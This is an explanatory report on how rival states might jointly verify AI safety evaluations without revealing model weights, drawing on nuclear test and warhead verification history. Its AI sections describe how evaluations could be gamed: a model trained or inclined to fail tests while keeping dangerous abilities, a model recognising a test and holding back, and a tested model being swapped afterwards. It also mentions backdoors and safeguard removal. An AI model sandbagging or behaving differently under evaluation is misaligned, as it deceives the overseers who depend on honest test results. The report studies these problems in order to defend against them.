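# Could rival states jointly verify AI safety evaluations without exposing model weights?

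## What would be checked and what would stay secret

Joint verification of AI safety evaluations is a proposed way for two states that distrust each other, chiefly the United States and China, to confirm each other's safety tests of their most capable AI models without handing over the models. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Verification, a term from arms control, means checking whether another party's declaration is true.

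Joint verification is of interest because a government that holds back a risky model, or spends months making it safer, may fear that its rival will do neither. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Checking is difficult because the model being examined is also what a rival would want to steal. In this section, the host is the party whose model is examined, and the inspector is the party that examines it.

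### Why a copy of the weights is a copy of the model

A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, is essentially a very large file of numbers called model weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open models, describes weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input.

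A thief with this file and enough chips can run the model with its full capabilities, where the developer can't monitor it, and without repeating the training. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and Baker and colleagues describe frontier development and deployment as billion-dollar undertakings. The thief can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that bad actors can disable such safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples.

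Some developers publish their models' weights. Secrecy is mostly not a problem for these open-weight models, because a rival can download and test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, including American and Chinese developers, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A rival therefore cannot download most of the models it would most want to check.

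### The parts of a safety evaluation

An evaluation starts with questions or tasks. In biology, these might be questions about laboratory procedure that are hard even for trained virologists. For cyberattacks, the task might be to break into a simulated network. The evaluator then has to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses to answer a question about a toxin may still be able to answer it, so evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. They may also give the model tools, let it try many times or train it further on relevant examples. To score the results, a program checks whether an attack worked, or an expert grades an answer. A threshold sets the level at which a result calls for action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

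Each of these choices can change the score, so the Singapore Consensus recommends that evaluation reports document the system version, the environment, the tasks, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. It also notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers missed a danger.

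Suppose two states agree on a set of one hundred cyberattack tasks and a threshold of twenty, and each declares that its most capable model completed fewer than twenty. The numbers are invented, but this kind of rule is realistic. Baker and colleagues use the example of a rule that a model must score below some value on a specific risk evaluation.

### Six doubts about one declaration

The declaration fits in a sentence, and a suspicious reader could question it in six ways.

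1. *Did the host test the model it declared?* Developers keep many versions of a model. An older or more heavily safeguarded version might stay under twenty where the declared one would not.
2. *Did the host run the agreed test?* It could swap in harder tasks, withhold tools, or allow one attempt where the agreement allowed ten.
3. *Did the host report the result faithfully?* The model may have completed thirty-five tasks.
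4. *Is the tested model the one in use?* The host could modify or replace the model after the test.
5. *Does the host have models that it has not declared?* The words "most capable" are a claim about everything else the host owns.
6. *Does the test measure the danger?* A model might fail most of the hundred tasks and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested, or it might recognise the test and hold back.

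Researchers divide the problem in different ways. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties in evaluating a foreign model: ensuring that the correct model is tested, protecting both parties' secrets, and making the evaluation effective. They regard security as a set of fairly narrow technical problems and effectiveness as a long-term scientific one. Baker and colleagues mainly distinguish between declared and undeclared activity. For declared activity, the inspector has to confirm that the host's account is accurate and then that the models it covers have the required properties. For undeclared activity, the inspector has to account for the use of known data centres and rule out hidden ones. They analyse separately whether a technical rule captures the danger that worried the governments.

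Ordinary commercial practice leaves several of these doubts unresolved, even between parties on good terms. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates the readiness of techniques for overseeing AI models in use, examined the evaluation services of three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google. None of them cryptographically signs the results, so a recipient has no independent proof that the test ran as described.

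It is also hard to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none of the nine published information that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering customers was the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 for several successive versions of its model. A company can also change the filters, standing instructions or routing around a model without changing its weights. The study used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so a company might still be able to prove privately to an inspector that the tested model is the one in use.

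This problem gets worse over time. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes an auditor who certifies a system on one date, after which the developer changes it under the same name. The certificate stays in force but no longer describes the system that is running. With the two declarations, a rival could infer little about the model in service in June from a score of nineteen in March.

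### Secrets on both sides

The host will not let the inspector examine the model freely, although doing so would settle most of these doubts. The inspector has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other, with subscripts M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator requires something that the owner keeps private, so that P_M and R_E overlap. The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something that the evaluator keeps private, so that P_E and R_M overlap. An arrangement with mutual privacy, in which the evaluator does not see the weights and the owner does not see the test questions, would resolve the problem.

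Besides the weights, the developer would keep secret the model's architecture, training methods and training data, as well as the details of its safeguards, which could help an attacker get around them. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival could therefore gain a good deal from learning a training method, even without seeing the weights.

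Evaluators keep their questions secret for two main reasons. The more familiar one is that a developer who has the questions can train on them. Unlike a pupil who memorises exam answers to score well, a developer being tested for dangerous capabilities wants a low score. It could train the model to fail or refuse the agreed tasks while the underlying ability remained. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official American test from signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure, and made the emission controls less effective at other times. They add that an AI developer would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

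The other reason to keep the test questions secret is that they can be hazardous to share. Discussing a possible treaty between the United States and China in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) observes that testing a model's insight into biological weapons may require knowledge of such weapons. A state that shared the test could therefore reveal some of the knowledge it wanted to contain.

A developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, but the simplest way to get it is to watch the evaluation, which exposes the evaluator's questions. Outside evaluators commonly send their questions to servers that the developer runs, and they have to trust the developer's word that it keeps no record. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

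There are good reasons to let the developer see the test. Outsiders can judge the quality of an open test, and a developer that knows the method can help improve it. Anthropic said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that accrediting evaluators and giving them deeper access to models could recover much of the benefit. Between rival states, the developer's potential help is a much weaker reason for openness, because an inspector cannot assume that the host wants the test to succeed. Letting others judge the test's quality still matters somewhat, because a host has reason to fear a test that is unfair or designed to extract secrets.

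The Singapore Consensus calls this two-sided arrangement "double-blindness" and treats it as an ideal for evaluation infrastructure. American and Chinese researchers have therefore endorsed the same technical goal, though the document binds neither government.

### What each level of access reveals

How much an inspector can learn about a model depends on how much access they have to its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

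With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that show up in answers, but the results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at drawing those abilities out. The evaluator can test only a small fraction of possible inputs, and black-box testing is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

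Grey-box access also gives evaluators some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and often lets them train the model further on their own data. This access makes their estimates more precise, and the additional training gives them a better idea of the most the model could do. But they may also be able to work out the model's size and features of its architecture from the probabilities.

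White-box access lets evaluators inspect and modify all the model's internal signals, so they can look for abilities that questioning alone would miss. It also carries the greatest risk, since an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. To protect itself, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator work through a controlled interface. But the evaluator then faces the earlier problem again, because its questions pass through the other side's machines.

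Harack reports that developers today generally give outside evaluators only black-box access. Evaluators also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

Even complete access to one model reveals nothing about a second model in another building, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the whole company and grades audits by what they could miss. The lowest of its four levels lasts a few weeks or months and relies on black-box access and limited documents. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but it takes the company's statements largely at face value and would miss undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment. At the third level, auditors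 have white-box access for years, but Brundage and colleagues still think a very sceptical party would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. Only the highest level, which they call "treaty-grade" and connect with verification between the United States and China, assumes that a party with ample resources is trying to cheat. In January 2026 they judged this level infeasible at the time, and possible by late 2027 at the earliest if significant investment began soon.

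### Which evidence bears on which doubt

For the two states with their threshold of twenty, no single kind of evidence covers the whole declaration. The table groups the main kinds by the doubts each could reduce if it worked as intended.

| Kind of evidence | What it can help to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own report | Nothing independently; it fixes the claim for others to check | All six doubts |
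| The inspector repeats some or all of the test through an interface | That the reported score is right for the model behind the interface | Which model that is |
| A commitment, meaning a short cryptographic fingerprint that binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them | That the same weights were present at the test and in use | Changes to the software around the model; other models |
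| A signed statement from a secure chip, or a mathematical proof of the computation | That the agreed test ran on the committed weights and gave the reported score | Other models; the worth of the test |
| An accounting of AI chips and data centres | That no large undeclared training or deployment is under way | Small-scale activity |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Any fact about the host's conduct that people know and will reveal | How much those people are hiding |
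| Research on the tests themselves | That a low score means low danger | Whether either state kept to the agreement |

A host that meant to cheat would look for the weakest check. Baker and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a verification system's chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at its least reliable point. If the inspector could confirm a score of nineteen beyond doubt but could not look for undeclared models, the host could leave its stronger model out of the declaration.

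## The 1988 joint measurement of nuclear tests

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tried out a verification method on nuclear devices that each kept secret from the other. Each country exploded a device underground at its own test site while scientists from the other measured the blast with cables a few metres away. The governments hoped this Joint Verification Experiment would settle how to check a limit on nuclear tests that they had agreed 14 years earlier. The experiment dealt mainly with whether the host reports its result faithfully, which is one of the doubts a rival might raise about a declared AI test.

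### A limit without an agreed measurement

President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. The treaty bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the 150-kiloton limit more to bargaining in Washington than to verification. The director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits.

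The limit applied from 31 March 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Both governments said they were observing the limit in the meantime. During those 14 years the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

The delay also postponed an exchange of data that would have made checking easier. The original protocol required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct part of its test sites. Without ratification, the two countries exchanged no such data until June 1988.

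Seismologists needed these yields because they cannot read the size of an explosion directly from a seismogram. They measure the strength of the waves that reach distant stations and convert it into a yield with a formula fitted to past explosions:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants derived from past tests. The correction allows for differences in how well the rock under each test site carries seismic waves. American analysts had fitted their formula mainly to explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The colder, older rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits that energy well, so without a correction the formula overestimates the yield of Soviet tests. The Americans had already seen how large the error could be when the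 Nevada formula put their own 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the Air Force's monitoring agency accepted that it had to correct for this bias, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the American accusations of "likely" Soviet violations, which continued through the 1980s. Some who suspected cheating put Soviet tests at 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

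*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the charges that Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method of estimation. The same methods put about as many American tests above it. Because measurements scatter around the true value, a country that tests at the limit will produce some readings above it without breaking the rule. The office found the Soviet record consistent with compliance.

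Better recordings from inside the Soviet Union could have narrowed the dispute, but the two sides had disagreed over foreign instruments and inspectors since 1963, when they failed to agree on a yearly number of inspections. A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, made the breakthrough in May 1986, when it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size nearby for the project. One instrument clearly recorded an explosion of just 0.01 kilotons from 255 kilometres away.

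The project gave scientists some of the data they lacked and showed that the Soviet government would accept American instruments close to a nuclear test site, but it did not change the American government's position. When members of Congress proposed 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union in 1987, the White House rejected the idea, even as it criticised seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory.

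### How CORRTEX turns a crushed cable into a yield

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), a method that would put American equipment at the Soviet test site. CORRTEX estimates an underground explosion's energy from the speed of its shock wave close to the blast, an approach called hydrodynamic yield measurement. Near the blast, the pressure is so high that rock behaves like a fluid, and a larger explosion drives a faster wave.

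Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, sets out the procedure, which has five steps.

1. The host lowers the device down a hole, typically about 650 metres deep for a test near the limit. The inspectors run an electrical cable down a "satellite" hole, which passes within about ten metres of the device and goes slightly deeper.
2. A recorder on the surface sends a stream of electrical pulses down the cable, at intervals of 10 to 90 millionths of a second. Each pulse reflects and returns.
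3. The explosion sends out a shock wave that crushes the cable, first at the point nearest the device and then progressively higher. The pulses now reflect from the crushed point. Their travel time gives the remaining length of cable to within about ten centimetres.
4. The inspectors convert this length into the radius of the shock wave. Suppose that the cable is vertical and lies a distance d from the device, that L₀ is the length of cable down to the point where crushing starts, and that L(t) is the length left at time t. Pythagoras's theorem then gives R(t) = √(d² + (L₀ − L(t))²).
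5. Analysts fit a curve to the radius at each moment and read the yield from it.

For the last step, the administration proposed an equation known as the Los Alamos Formula:

R(t) = a · W^(1/3) · (t / W^(1/3))^b

R is the radius in metres, t the time in milliseconds and W the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b come from earlier explosions, and Lamb uses a = 6.29 and b = 0.475. With these values, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion travels about 18 metres in the first 1.5 milliseconds.

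The calculated yield rises with nearly the sixth power of the radius, so a small error in distance produces a large error in yield. An inspector who overstated those 18 metres by one metre would calculate about 200 kilotons. Lamb likewise estimates that a one-metre error changes the result by about 50 kilotons for tests near the limit. The method therefore depends on careful surveys of both holes, which American teams made with laser or gyroscopic equipment.

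The formula's accuracy also depends on the rock. The formula is an empirical fit and works only for a short period, from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds after a 150-kiloton explosion. During that period, the shock wave's position happens to vary little between the types of rock in which the United States had tested, most of them in Nevada. Lamb warns that other rocks behave differently. When he applied the formula to a small explosion in loose sediment, the estimates ranged from 30 to 82 per cent of the true yield.

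Analysts also have to choose which part of the data to use. For a 62-kiloton American explosion in granite, van der Vink and Paine report an average estimate of 110 kilotons from a broad time window and 60 kilotons from a narrower one. The analysts knew from experience which window to prefer.

Some of these weaknesses came from the simple formula. In *Hydrodynamic Methods for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, Lamb, Sullivan and colleagues (1992) used a fuller model of the shock wave and estimated the yields of six explosions to within 8 per cent. Those six were the only ones with suitable unclassified data. By 1988 the US government had used CORRTEX cables in about 100 tests, only a few of them with the cable in a satellite hole, but it kept the recordings classified. Outside scientists could check the physics but had little evidence for checking the government's claims about accuracy.

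### The argument over accuracy

The State Department expected CORRTEX to have an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at the Soviet site for explosions above 50 kilotons, meaning that 95 readings out of 100 should fall between the true yield divided by 1.3 and multiplied by 1.3. For a 150-kiloton explosion, that range is about 115 to 195 kilotons. The administration put the factor for seismic measurements from a distance at 2, which gives a range of 75 to 300 kilotons for the same explosion.

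The Office of Technology Assessment disputed the second figure. It argued that the factor of 2 understated what seismology could do, because government analysts relied on one kind of seismic wave when they could have combined several. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of 2 together give about 1.5. Combining methods reduces only random error. The bias from the rock remains until the site is calibrated with explosions of known yield, after which the office expected seismology to match CORRTEX.

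| Method | Uncertainty factor | Expected readings for a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Distant seismology, as the administration described it | 2 | 75 to 300 kilotons |
| Several seismic methods combined, site not calibrated | 1.5 | 100 to 225 kilotons |
| Several seismic methods combined, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons |
| CORRTEX at the Soviet site, as the State Department expected | 1.3 | 115 to 195 kilotons |

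On this view, the United States needed CORRTEX for at most one or two calibration explosions. The administration replied that CORRTEX was a "direct" measurement and so inherently better. Lamb rejects the distinction, because CORRTEX and seismic methods both infer the yield from the movement of rock. Van der Vink and Paine add that CORRTEX reached its expected accuracy only with detailed knowledge of the rock and strict rules for placing the device, and that the same information would have improved seismic estimates too. Administration witnesses told Congress that the office's study was flawed, but they provided no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

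The critics were a small, overlapping group. Van der Vink had directed the office's study, Lamb had worked on it as a contractor, Sykes had sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. Their statistical argument does not depend on their independence, and a little outside evidence supports it. A Soviet journal later published the yields of past tests, and a station in Norway had recorded a suitable type of seismic wave from four of them. All four seismic measurements were within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Four tests are too few to establish that figure, but they are evidence against the claim that distant seismology was hopelessly imprecise.

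How much accuracy the treaty needed was a separate question. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a 300-kiloton explosion would have only one chance in 40 of reading 150 kilotons or less, and two such explosions would have one chance in 1,600 of both doing so. Defense Department witnesses nevertheless described the uncertainty as if a Soviet test that read 150 kilotons could easily have been 300. The error could also make a violation look even larger, so a state planning to cheat repeatedly could not rely on every test reading low.

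Even with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, measurements could not sharply separate tests just above the 150-kiloton limit from those just below it. Lamb calculates that a 164-kiloton explosion would still have one chance in four of appearing to comply. Whether that matters depends on what a state could gain from the extra 14 kilotons, so the Office of Technology Assessment treats adequate verification as partly a political judgement. The two sides could at least debate this in kilotons, a unit they shared, whereas scores on AI tests have no such common unit.

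### The decision to cooperate

The governments agreed to the experiment while this argument was still going on. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August, offering to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. The United States declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Two months later it proposed experiments at both countries' test sites to compare verification methods. Full negotiations on nuclear testing began in November, and President Reagan and Gorbachev approved the joint experiment at their Washington summit in December.

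Weapons scientists then joined the diplomats. Specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had never worked together before, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. In January 1988, twenty experts from each country visited the other's test site to see how it prepared an explosion. The final agreement, which the two foreign ministers signed in Moscow at the end of May, ran to 105 single-spaced pages. It entitled each side to measure both explosions with cables and seismic instruments.

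Both governments had mixed motives. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX partly to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests. They quote Frank Gaffney, a former Defense Department official, who wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues regarded the method's limits as virtues, because working on a technique that was no use for a complete ban took time away from negotiating one. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow went along to avoid offending Washington while it sought agreements on larger weapons questions. Van der Vink and Paine wanted a complete ban, but Gaffney's account is harder to dismiss because he shared the aims he described.

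This history limits the experiment's value as a precedent for AI. The two leaders had decided to cooperate before the measurements began, and they were verifying a limit that their predecessors had set in 1974. The United States and China would have to agree on what to limit as well as how to measure it.

### Protecting the secrets of the device

Radiochemistry, the most informative way to measure yield, was never a realistic choice for inspectors. Radiochemists can estimate yield precisely from the products of the nuclear reactions, but they may need to know something about the device's design, and their analysis can reveal more. The administration favoured CORRTEX because it expected the method to measure yield without exposing anything else of importance. Unlike an inspection of a stored warhead, CORRTEX did not require instruments that examined the weapon itself.

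Hosts still had reason to worry about the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which cables and recorders pick up. CORRTEX uses the pulse's arrival to mark the start of the explosion, but Lamb notes that detailed analysis of the signal would reveal sensitive information about the device's design and performance. American engineers therefore designed the recorder not to capture that information, and the United States could insist that Soviet equipment at the Nevada site not capture it either. A host could also require the visitors to keep their recorders inside metal enclosures that block such signals.

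The canister that held the device was a harder problem because accuracy conflicted with secrecy. A long canister can distort the shock wave, and van der Vink and Paine report that placing the device at one end could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Inspectors therefore had to examine the outside of the canister and confirm its dimensions, but for some advanced weapons the exterior alone could reveal sensitive details unless the host took special precautions. Limits on the canister's size and the equipment around it would make the measurement more reliable but would constrain the host's weapons programme. The American laboratories studied the proposed restrictions and judged them manageable for the tests planned over the next several years.

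The inspectors would also spend about eight to ten weeks at one of the most secret places in the host country, because preparing the holes and installing the device usually took that long. They could watch these preparations. The United States concluded that it could accept this at its Nevada test site and drew up detailed plans for managing the visits.

The satellite hole kept the visitors' equipment further from the host's. It also kept the cable away from jets of energy that can travel up the pipes in the main hole and ruin the reading. However, a cable in the same hole as the device would be easier to install and its readings easier to interpret. The separate hole also required extra drilling, and surveyors had to measure the distance between the holes very accurately.

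The Soviet Union had originally suggested that each country bring its own device to the other's test site. The visiting inspectors would then have known roughly what yield to expect and could have judged both methods against it. Instead, each host exploded its own device, which kept the devices in their owners' hands but left the inspectors with no independent value for the true yield. The two sides agreed to treat the hydrodynamic reading from the device's own hole as the official yield, so they were using one version of the disputed method as the standard for judging the others.

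### The two explosions

The American test, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. An Energy Department manager said that it cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The device was real, but a host that stages a test for visitors can choose a device it is less worried about exposing. In that respect, the experiment was easier than routine inspection of whatever the host was developing.

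Soviet scientists reportedly measured Kearsarge with cables in both holes. They also had recordings from the Soviet Union's own distant seismic network and from stations that the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy had set up near the Nevada site as the American half of their project. The American team made its own hydrodynamic measurements and used the national seismic network.

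The results embarrassed the method's sponsors. Press reports put the expected yield at about 140 kilotons, and distant seismic measurements by both countries reportedly agreed. The two CORRTEX readings were about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty limit. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that American equipment had registered a "violation" by the United States.

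A reading of 163 kilotons for a 140-kiloton explosion is well within a factor of 1.3, as van der Vink and Paine point out. It fits less well with the State Department's claim that the method was accurate to within 15 per cent in Nevada. Lamb calculates that if the method were that accurate, two readings this high would occur together only about once in 300 explosions. His figure probably overstates how unlikely the readings were, since a single mistaken assumption about the rock could have raised both. Still, the Energy Department reportedly decided to make a radiochemical estimate as well. The episode also showed that a reading slightly over the limit could prove little about Soviet conduct.

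The Soviet test followed near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. American engineers flew in their own drilling rig and, at Soviet invitation, drilled the satellite hole to their own specifications. They placed CORRTEX cables in both holes. Lamb wrote shortly before the explosion that the United States was so committed to the hydrodynamic method that it had chosen not to collect seismic data near the site. It could still use its distant seismic network.

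Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion independently from two types of seismic wave. They obtained 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Seismologists had worked out the calibration curves for these estimates before the explosion, so the match was a fair test of the curves. It also supported the earlier conclusion that past Soviet explosions had stayed within the limit.

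The result was weaker evidence that seismology could equal the precision claimed for CORRTEX. Sykes and Ekstrom gave it an uncertainty factor of 1.62 at the 95 per cent level, so the true yield could have been from about 70 to 183 kilotons. The close agreement was partly luck. The result did rule out the factor of 2 as a fair description of what seismologists could achieve, and it suggested that their assumptions about the rock under Semipalatinsk were about right.

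On the day of the Soviet explosion, before such comparisons were available, the White House declared in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the two tests had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use. Although the two governments had shared their measurements, the US government later refused to release the official yields of the Soviet test and five earlier Soviet explosions, even to its own scientists. According to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had given permission for their release.

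Some participants valued the personal contact more than the data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later called the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result. He was recalling a project he had reason to be proud of, but the specialists who worked on it did go on to help negotiate the rules for routine measurement.

### The 1990 protocol

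Those rules took the form of a new protocol to the treaty, and the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974) includes its text. The protocol gave both countries the same inspection rights, which depended on the yield the host planned. For tests above 50 kilotons, the inspecting country could use hydrodynamic measurement, seismic measurement at designated stations, or both. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send people to examine conditions at the site and check the host's data, but above 50 it had to choose between this inspection and hydrodynamic measurement.

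Several provisions addressed ways a host might avoid a meaningful check. If a country carried out too few large tests, the other could still measure some of its biggest ones, two a year for the first five years and normally one a year after that. If the host moved a test significantly, or raised its planned yield from below 50 kilotons to above 50, the inspecting side could reconsider which checks it wanted. If it then chose to carry out checks, the host had to wait at least 180 days after the new notice before testing.

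The protocol also dealt with unusual canisters. It defined a standard arrangement of the device and its surroundings in which CORRTEX would work. If a test above 50 kilotons departed from this arrangement, the inspecting side could demand a "reference test" that followed it. Inspectors would measure the reference test on site, observe both explosions from a distance and compare them. The host could reveal less about the unusual device, and the inspectors would gain a calibration point for their seismic estimates. This use of CORRTEX to make seismology more accurate was much of what the critics had recommended.

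The American charge of "likely" violations had already softened by February 1990, when the Bush administration's annual report on Soviet compliance referred only to "past evidence" that some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

The James Martin Center credits the experiment with making ratification possible. The experiment gave the two governments a tested procedure and negotiators who had first-hand experience with it. But van der Vink and Paine argue that the treaty had waited so long mainly because Americans disagreed about whether to limit testing at all. If they are right, the experiment removed an objection that the administration had done much to create. The two accounts can both be true, because senators had voiced real concern about measuring Soviet tests and could now point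 to the experiment as a remedy.

The United States never used its new rights on a Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, and Russia had not resumed testing when van der Vink and Paine wrote in 1993. By then the question was whether anyone was testing in secret. CORRTEX could not detect undeclared tests because it needs advance notice, weeks of access and a hole beside the device. The two countries still relied on seismology to detect secret explosions, and a joint programme was building a network of about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union.

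## Information barriers in nuclear warhead inspection

CORRTEX measured a nuclear explosion from a nearby hole, but an inspector who wants to confirm that a rival is dismantling its warheads has to get closer to the weapon. The host presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. Radiation from the container could show whether that is true, but it also carries information about the weapon's design. For more than thirty years, weapons laboratories and universities have tried to build equipment that can check the declaration without revealing anything else about the weapon. Their work is the closest precedent for checking an AI model without seeing its weights.

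### Why the inspector cannot simply look

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which is easy because they are large. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, attribute this partly to an assumption that these vehicles were a good guide to a state's nuclear strength, and partly to the difficulty of checking warheads without revealing their designs. New START, the most recent of these treaties, expired in February 2026. It limited only deployed long-range weapons, not stored, short-range or retired warheads. A treaty that covered those would need a way to test the warheads themselves. Otherwise, as *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) points out, a state could dismantle fakes and keep the real weapons in a secret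 reserve.

Field Test 34, an exercise the United States staged in 1967, showed how badly access and secrecy conflict. Teams of inspectors tried to tell real weapons from fakes during a demonstrated destruction. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010), a history published by the non-governmental organisation VERTIC, reports that many of the inspectors' verdicts were mostly guesses when they had little access. They would have needed complete access to be reasonably certain. Yet they also picked up 56 per cent of the classified and other information that the exercise exposed. The official report concluded that they missed the rest because they lacked training and experience, not because the inspection methods protected it.

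Measuring instruments do not resolve this conflict. In the early 2000s, British scientists recorded the radiation from several of their own warheads inside a classified facility. Fairly simple equipment could detect the nuclear material, though often only from within a few metres. They also concluded that someone with the raw readings might be able to work out the warhead's design.

### Attributes and templates

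An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The detector inside takes a full measurement, which contains secret information. A processor compares the data with criteria both sides have accepted, and the inspector sees a green or red light.

There are two published ways to set the criteria. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes the merits of each. Under the attribute approach, the two sides agree on a few unclassified properties that a warhead or component should have, such as a minimum mass of a certain material, and the barrier reports whether the object passes each threshold. Under the template approach, the equipment records a detailed radiation fingerprint of the object and compares it with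 that of a reference item that the inspector already believes to be genuine.

Attribute checks are easier to negotiate because nobody has to produce a classified item before or during the inspection. They are also easier to cheat, because once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows which substitutions will pass. A suitable lump of plutonium may pass just as a weapon component would. A rule that an AI model must score below twenty on a known set of tasks has much the same weakness.

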